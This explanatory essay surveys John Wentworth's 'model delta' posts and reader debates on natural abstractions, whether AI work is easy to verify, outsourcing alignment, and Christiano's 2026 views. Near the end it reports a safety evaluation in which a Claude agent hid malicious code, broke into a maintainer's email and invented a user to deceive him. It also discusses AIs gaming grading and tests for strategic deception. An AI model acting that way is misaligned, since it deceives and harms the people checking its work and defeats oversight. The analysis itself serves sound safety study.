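Several commenters thought Wentworth had put the disagreement in the wrong place. One divided a mind into a world-model and everything else, such as planning and goals. On this reading, MIRI mainly claims that everything else will be alien, and it can stay neutral about whether the world-model will be. Researchers might find the AI's concept of human flourishing and still not know whether the AI was planning to promote it, just considering it, or doing something we have no word for. The commenter thought MIRI would put the probability of doom above 90% even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, because MIRI doesn't expect anyone to work out how to use natural abstractions in time.

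Others agreed on different grounds. One expected Yudkowsky to accept that "chair", "temperature" and "carbon" are natural concepts, but to regard awe and laughter as natural only for minds built like ours. A former MIRI researcher recalled worrying more than Yudkowsky did about whether an AI's concepts would match ours. Yudkowsky had seemed to think the problem would probably get solved along the way, since a concept like the carbon atoms in a diamond is stable.

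These are other people's guesses about Yudkowsky, but they fit his own remark that more of the disagreement was about aiming the AI. They also fit his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs built with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. An AI could share all our concepts and still have such preferences.

If the commenters are right, the delta explains the disagreement in only one direction. Without the hypothesis, Wentworth finds a 99% chance of doom reasonable. If Yudkowsky accepted it, he might lower his estimate from 99% to somewhere above 90%. He would still need to be persuaded that researchers can find the right concept inside an AI and aim the AI at it before someone builds a dangerous system. Wentworth also thinks this is difficult, but his research plan depends on it being possible, so whether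 it can be done in time may be the more important difference between them.

### Evidence from humans and neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence on shared concepts is already normal. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear the word. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret. Researchers can merge separate networks into one that works, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

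This makes it hard to believe that today's AIs are completely alien, but it is weaker evidence about the AIs that Yudkowsky worries about. Human babies have very similar brains, which could explain why they learn the same concepts. Language models learn from text that humans wrote, so they would pick up human concepts even if those concepts were natural only for us. One commenter remarked that everyone should expect language models' concepts to overlap heavily with ours, and that what matters is what happens as the models become more capable. The evidence is also stronger for concepts like trees and bridges than for corrigibility.

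In 2024, readers argued over sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. Anthropic and OpenAI had used it on their language models, and one reader called the results "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth's view. In Anthropic's model, the Golden Gate Bridge was linked to Alcatraz, San Francisco and other tourist destinations, much as it would be in a person's mind. The OpenAI paper's first author disagreed and considered the results weak evidence either way. He argued that features often look easier to explain than they are. One unit in GPT-2, for example, seemed to respond to "stop" but actually responded to "don't stop" and "won't stop". An autoencoder with 16 million features also captured so little of GPT-4's activity that replacing the activity with the autoencoder's output made the model perform about as well as one trained with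 10% of the computing power.

A better test would use networks that learn about the world without reading human descriptions of it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes training several kinds of network on images or video of real physical systems and checking whether they represent the same things. Wentworth calls this side of the research "much more wide open" than the mathematics, and few people are working on it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page puts the whole field at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

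Researchers could also look for conditions under which the hypothesis fails. Wentworth's best guess is that natural abstractions exist mainly because physics is local, meaning that things directly affect only what is near them in space and time. A reader suggested training networks in simulated worlds with many more dimensions, to see whether the networks develop concepts unlike ours.

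## The delta with Christiano: is good work easy to recognise?

Wentworth's best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, meaning that people who look at a piece of work can usually tell whether it is good. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky some chance of being right about concepts, but he puts "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right about verification. One reader objected that the post contains far too little evidence to dismiss the view so firmly, and Wentworth answered that convincing people wasn't the point.

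Christiano has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation", where generation means producing the work. Wentworth suspects that the intuition behind this is stronger than the phrase itself, and his critics mostly disputed that suspicion.

### From a fridge to the speed of AI progress

If you can recognise good work, you can delegate to someone who knows more than you do, because you can send back whatever is wrong. Otherwise, you get work that is good only in the ways you happen to notice. Wentworth thinks that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had missed and would gladly have paid to fix. He has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt before realising that the screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle. Buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, so manufacturers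 have little reason to remove them.

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about one product, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks into the building to replace it. They disagreed about how bad this design is and how bad the energy ratings for portable air conditioners are. Wentworth thinks hidden flaws are normal in most goods, while Christiano, as Wentworth understands him, thinks they are exceptions. Some readers' experience counted against Wentworth's view. One said that learning more about a popular product mostly revealed clever features they would never have thought of. Wentworth also guessed that engineers often know about the flaws, but that dysfunctional organisations and economic pressure keep them from fixing the problems. If so, customers' difficulty in judging products is only part of the reason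 the flaws persist.

To get Christiano's views, Wentworth changes his own belief to "verification is generally easy" and works through the consequences. Large organisations, which are deeply dysfunctional in his unaltered model, become reasonably efficient and serve their customers reasonably well, because managers can tell whether their staff are doing good work.

The same change makes sense of HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a thought experiment of Christiano's. In Wentworth's description, a person does a little work on a question and passes parts of it to a few AIs. Each does a little work and passes on smaller parts, until the parts are small enough to answer immediately. A commenter objected that HCH is an abstract definition rather than a design, and that a single AI system could be built to imitate its answers.

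An example with invented numbers shows why checking matters so much here. Suppose everyone splits their question into three, and this happens five times, giving 243 small questions at the bottom. If each answer is right 99% of the time, and one wrong answer spoils the result, the final answer is right only 9% of the time. If the people and AIs higher up catch and correct nine errors out of ten, that rises to 78%. Wentworth expects them to miss the errors that matter, and his response to HCH is "to run away screaming".

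Outsourcing alignment means having AI systems do most of the research on making more capable AI systems safe. Wentworth expects this to go wrong for the same reason his desk did. Humans don't fully understand what they want from the research or what to look for in it, so they would accept work with important hidden flaws. When he applies the delta, he finds that delegating the research "makes total sense".

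If customers can't recognise better products, many worthwhile improvements will remain unmade, including improvements to the algorithms behind AI. Wentworth therefore predicts that soon after AIs become better than humans at developing numerical algorithms by themselves, AI algorithms will become more efficient by several orders of magnitude, or at least a hundredfold. Takeoff, the transition to AI far beyond human ability, would then be fairly sudden. If better products are easy to recognise, people have already made most of the easy improvements, and takeoff will be smoother.

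### "Easier than" and "easy"

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that Wentworth had replaced the claim "verification is easier than generation" with the claim "verification is easy". Verification can take less work than generation and still take a lot of work.

Suppose a piece of software takes 1,000 hours to write and 400 hours to check. Checking is easier than writing, so a manager with 400 hours to spare should delegate the writing. But checking still isn't easy, since 400 hours is ten weeks of full-time work. If the manager has only 40 hours, she can check a tenth of the code, and should expect to find one of ten serious bugs spread evenly through it.

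Shah doesn't care much whether his fridge has flaws he hasn't noticed, unless building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Other readers pointed out that they can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a water bottle leaks, though they couldn't make either. Wentworth agreed that many properties are easy to check and therefore easy to outsource, but he thinks these rarely include everything that matters.

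Whether judging work is easier than doing it can also depend on how much of the project you are judging. A LessWrong moderator said he could review a colleague's finished code much faster than he could have written it. But he often couldn't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the whole plan. To be sure the company was going in the right direction, he would rather have made the decision himself. Another commenter noted that people who write their own code can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose.

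AI may make checking faster. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a second language model that points out possible bugs. A person can confirm a suspected bug much more easily than find it. This might greatly reduce the manager's 400 hours, but it doesn't help with bugs that the second model misses or fails to report.

Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's at the Alignment Research Center, also thought the post misdescribed Christiano. Xu wrote that Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy, or that delegation is "fundamentally viable". He gave the example that Christiano is good at hiring because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at their job. Christiano did not reply in the thread.

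A reader who opposed promoting the post called it "incredibly vague" and complained that Wentworth never explained why difficult checking makes delegation difficult. The reader also asked why Wentworth had discussed the original HCH, then eight years old, instead of newer work such as experiments in which AIs debate each other. The moderator who had promoted the post conceded that doing so might have been a mistake. He gave at least a 35% chance that in five years, once the public understood Christiano better, the post would look like a good pointer to where Christiano differs from many others.

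### Why Shah would outsource anyway

Shah's case for outsourcing alignment doesn't depend on alignment work being easy to check. He assumes that AI progress will continue without huge jumps, whatever safety researchers do, and that more capable systems will bring new safety problems. Suppose that researchers have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must now align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs aren't aligned, the researchers have already failed, and more research by humans alone probably wouldn't save them. If the first AIs are aligned, the researchers are more likely to succeed with the AIs' help. So researchers lose little by outsourcing and may gain a lot.

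The argument is strong if the next system is coming regardless. But people who could delay it would want to check whether the current AIs are aligned before going on. Shah acknowledges that the difficulty of verification affects whether to work on slowing AI down, though he doesn't consider it central. There is also a case between his two, in which an AI sincerely tries to help but produces research with a flaw that neither it nor its supervisors notice.

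Shah also thought air conditioners had very little bearing on alignment, and that human bureaucracies are too unlike groups of AIs to teach us much. Another commenter suggested that humans arguing about alignment are the closest thing we can observe to AIs arguing about it. Wentworth and Christiano have both watched that debate for years and have presumably seen the same lack of agreement. If that hasn't settled their dispute, evidence from computer monitors is unlikely to. They probably differ mainly over what changes when the researchers are superhuman.

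### Sudoku and fridges

Computer science seems to offer a general reason to think that checking is easier than solving. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Wentworth agrees, with 85–90% confidence.

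He argued in an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that people draw the wrong lesson from this. NP contains only problems that are easy to check, so the conjecture implies that some of these are much harder to solve than to check, but implies nothing about other problems.

In the 2024 thread, Wentworth said that most real-world problems, including choosing a fridge, are outside NP. To check that a fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values, he would have to write down a test that only the best fridge passes, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to do that. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values. In another example, 100 workers build a product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails, the worker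 who made the yellow connector still can't tell whether they did their job properly.

A commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a formal problem, so it isn't outside NP in the usual sense. Counting all the ways to satisfy a large logical formula is almost certainly outside NP, but a simple program could do it by trying every combination and counting the ones that work. Nobody can write even a hopelessly slow program for choosing Wentworth's fridge. If he could write a formula that quickly scored fridges by his values, he could score each one and buy the one with the highest score.

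The commenter is right, so complexity theory supports neither side. P ≠ NP doesn't show that alignment research is easy to check. The difficulty is that nobody has written down exactly what good alignment research would have to achieve, not that computing power is short.

### Properties that have to hold

Xu accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to check while relying on the much bolder claim that most or all of the important ones are. Wentworth answered that his argument needs only one such property. If a system must have some property for humans to survive it, and nobody can check for it, then humans can't safely outsource the system's alignment. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI, and whether its notion of "human" extends to new situations as ours does.

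Suppose a system must have ten such properties, the properties are independent, and researchers have some probability of securing each one. The chance that all ten hold is the product of those probabilities.

| Chance of securing each property | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.46 |

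In the second row, researchers have almost solved nine of the ten problems and still fail 91% of the time. Perfecting those nine adds only one percentage point, while raising the last property to 0.5 makes success five times as likely. Wentworth thinks alignment is like this because people will outsource whatever they can check, so the property they can't check becomes the bottleneck.

Xu's reply amounts to denying that the properties are independent. He pointed out that strategic deception is a large set of behaviours and that researchers can check for some of them. The results are evidence about the rest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a training process has produced a deceptive AI, that tests would catch such an AI 80% of the time, and that honest AIs always pass. If the AI passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 8%. But if a deceptive AI would be skilled enough that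 the tests would catch it only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 28%.

The moderator guessed that Xu would give this kind of selection more than a 30% chance of preventing disaster, and Wentworth less than 5%. Xu was more pessimistic than that, and thought the chance was "pretty low" if developers are committed to building a powerful AI whatever they find. He put more weight on developers being able to stop after finding simple deception, or to change the training and study more complicated deception. The moderator doubted that companies would stop, and thought it more likely than not that one would knowingly deploy deceptive AIs. He concluded that he and Xu disagreed mainly about politics, which he took as some evidence that verification wasn't the main delta between Wentworth and Christiano either.

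### Checking AI's work in 2026

In 2024, one commenter said he would be comfortable overseeing a team of AIs working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because people can check a proof. He thought much of alignment might be similar. An engineer with 45 years of experience replied that he hoped so, but that his own designs hardly ever behaved as expected in the real world. He listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, such as zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil.

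*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results fit the commenter's optimism about mathematics, but they are also consistent with Wentworth's delta, since proofs are among the easiest things to check. It remains unclear how much of alignment research is similarly easy to check.

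As AIs do more of the work, checking can become the slow part without getting any harder. In the software example, a team with 2,000 hours a year can write two of the 1,000-hour programs, or check five that an AI has written. However fast the AI works, the team can produce at most two and a half times as much as before unless it skips some checks or gets help with them. The team is still better off delegating, as Shah would expect, but it will be tempted to check less.

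In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano himself said that current AI risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. If he is right, reassuring results are like the 28% case above, where passing the tests changes little.

Wentworth's forecast about algorithms remains untested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate a hundredfold gain takes about two and a half years, but Wentworth expected a jump on top of the existing trend once AIs could do the research by themselves. Even a jump might be weak evidence about verification because, as a reader pointed out in 2024, it would depend largely on how much better than humans the first such AIs were. Developers can also measure how much computing power an algorithm saves, so good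 work is relatively easy to recognise in this part of AI research.

### Christiano's current views

Christiano has returned to public debate. He heads the Alignment Research Center again and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called the chance of an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" there, if development continues as fast as possible.

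In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) worries that training gives AIs a reason to get high scores, which isn't the same as helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and was being blocked by the project's maintainer, whose job was to check contributions. To deceive him, the agent hid what it had done, broke into his email, and invented a user to argue that its request was reasonable. The episode did come to light, however, so someone eventually managed to check the agent's behaviour.

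Someone who thought verification was generally easy probably wouldn't give that lecture, so it supports Xu, unless Christiano has changed his mind since 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suggests that he hasn't. Mowshowitz finds the world Christiano now describes remarkably close, apart from the timing, to one Christiano might have outlined in 2016.

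Wentworth was more accurate about Christiano's plan than about the belief behind it. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models and hopes that AIs will then work out how to align superintelligence, so his plan does outsource alignment. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. In 2024, Wentworth gave outsourcing a "significantly-nonzero" chance of success, though he didn't expect it to usually work. The two may agree much more about the plan's chances than their delta suggests.
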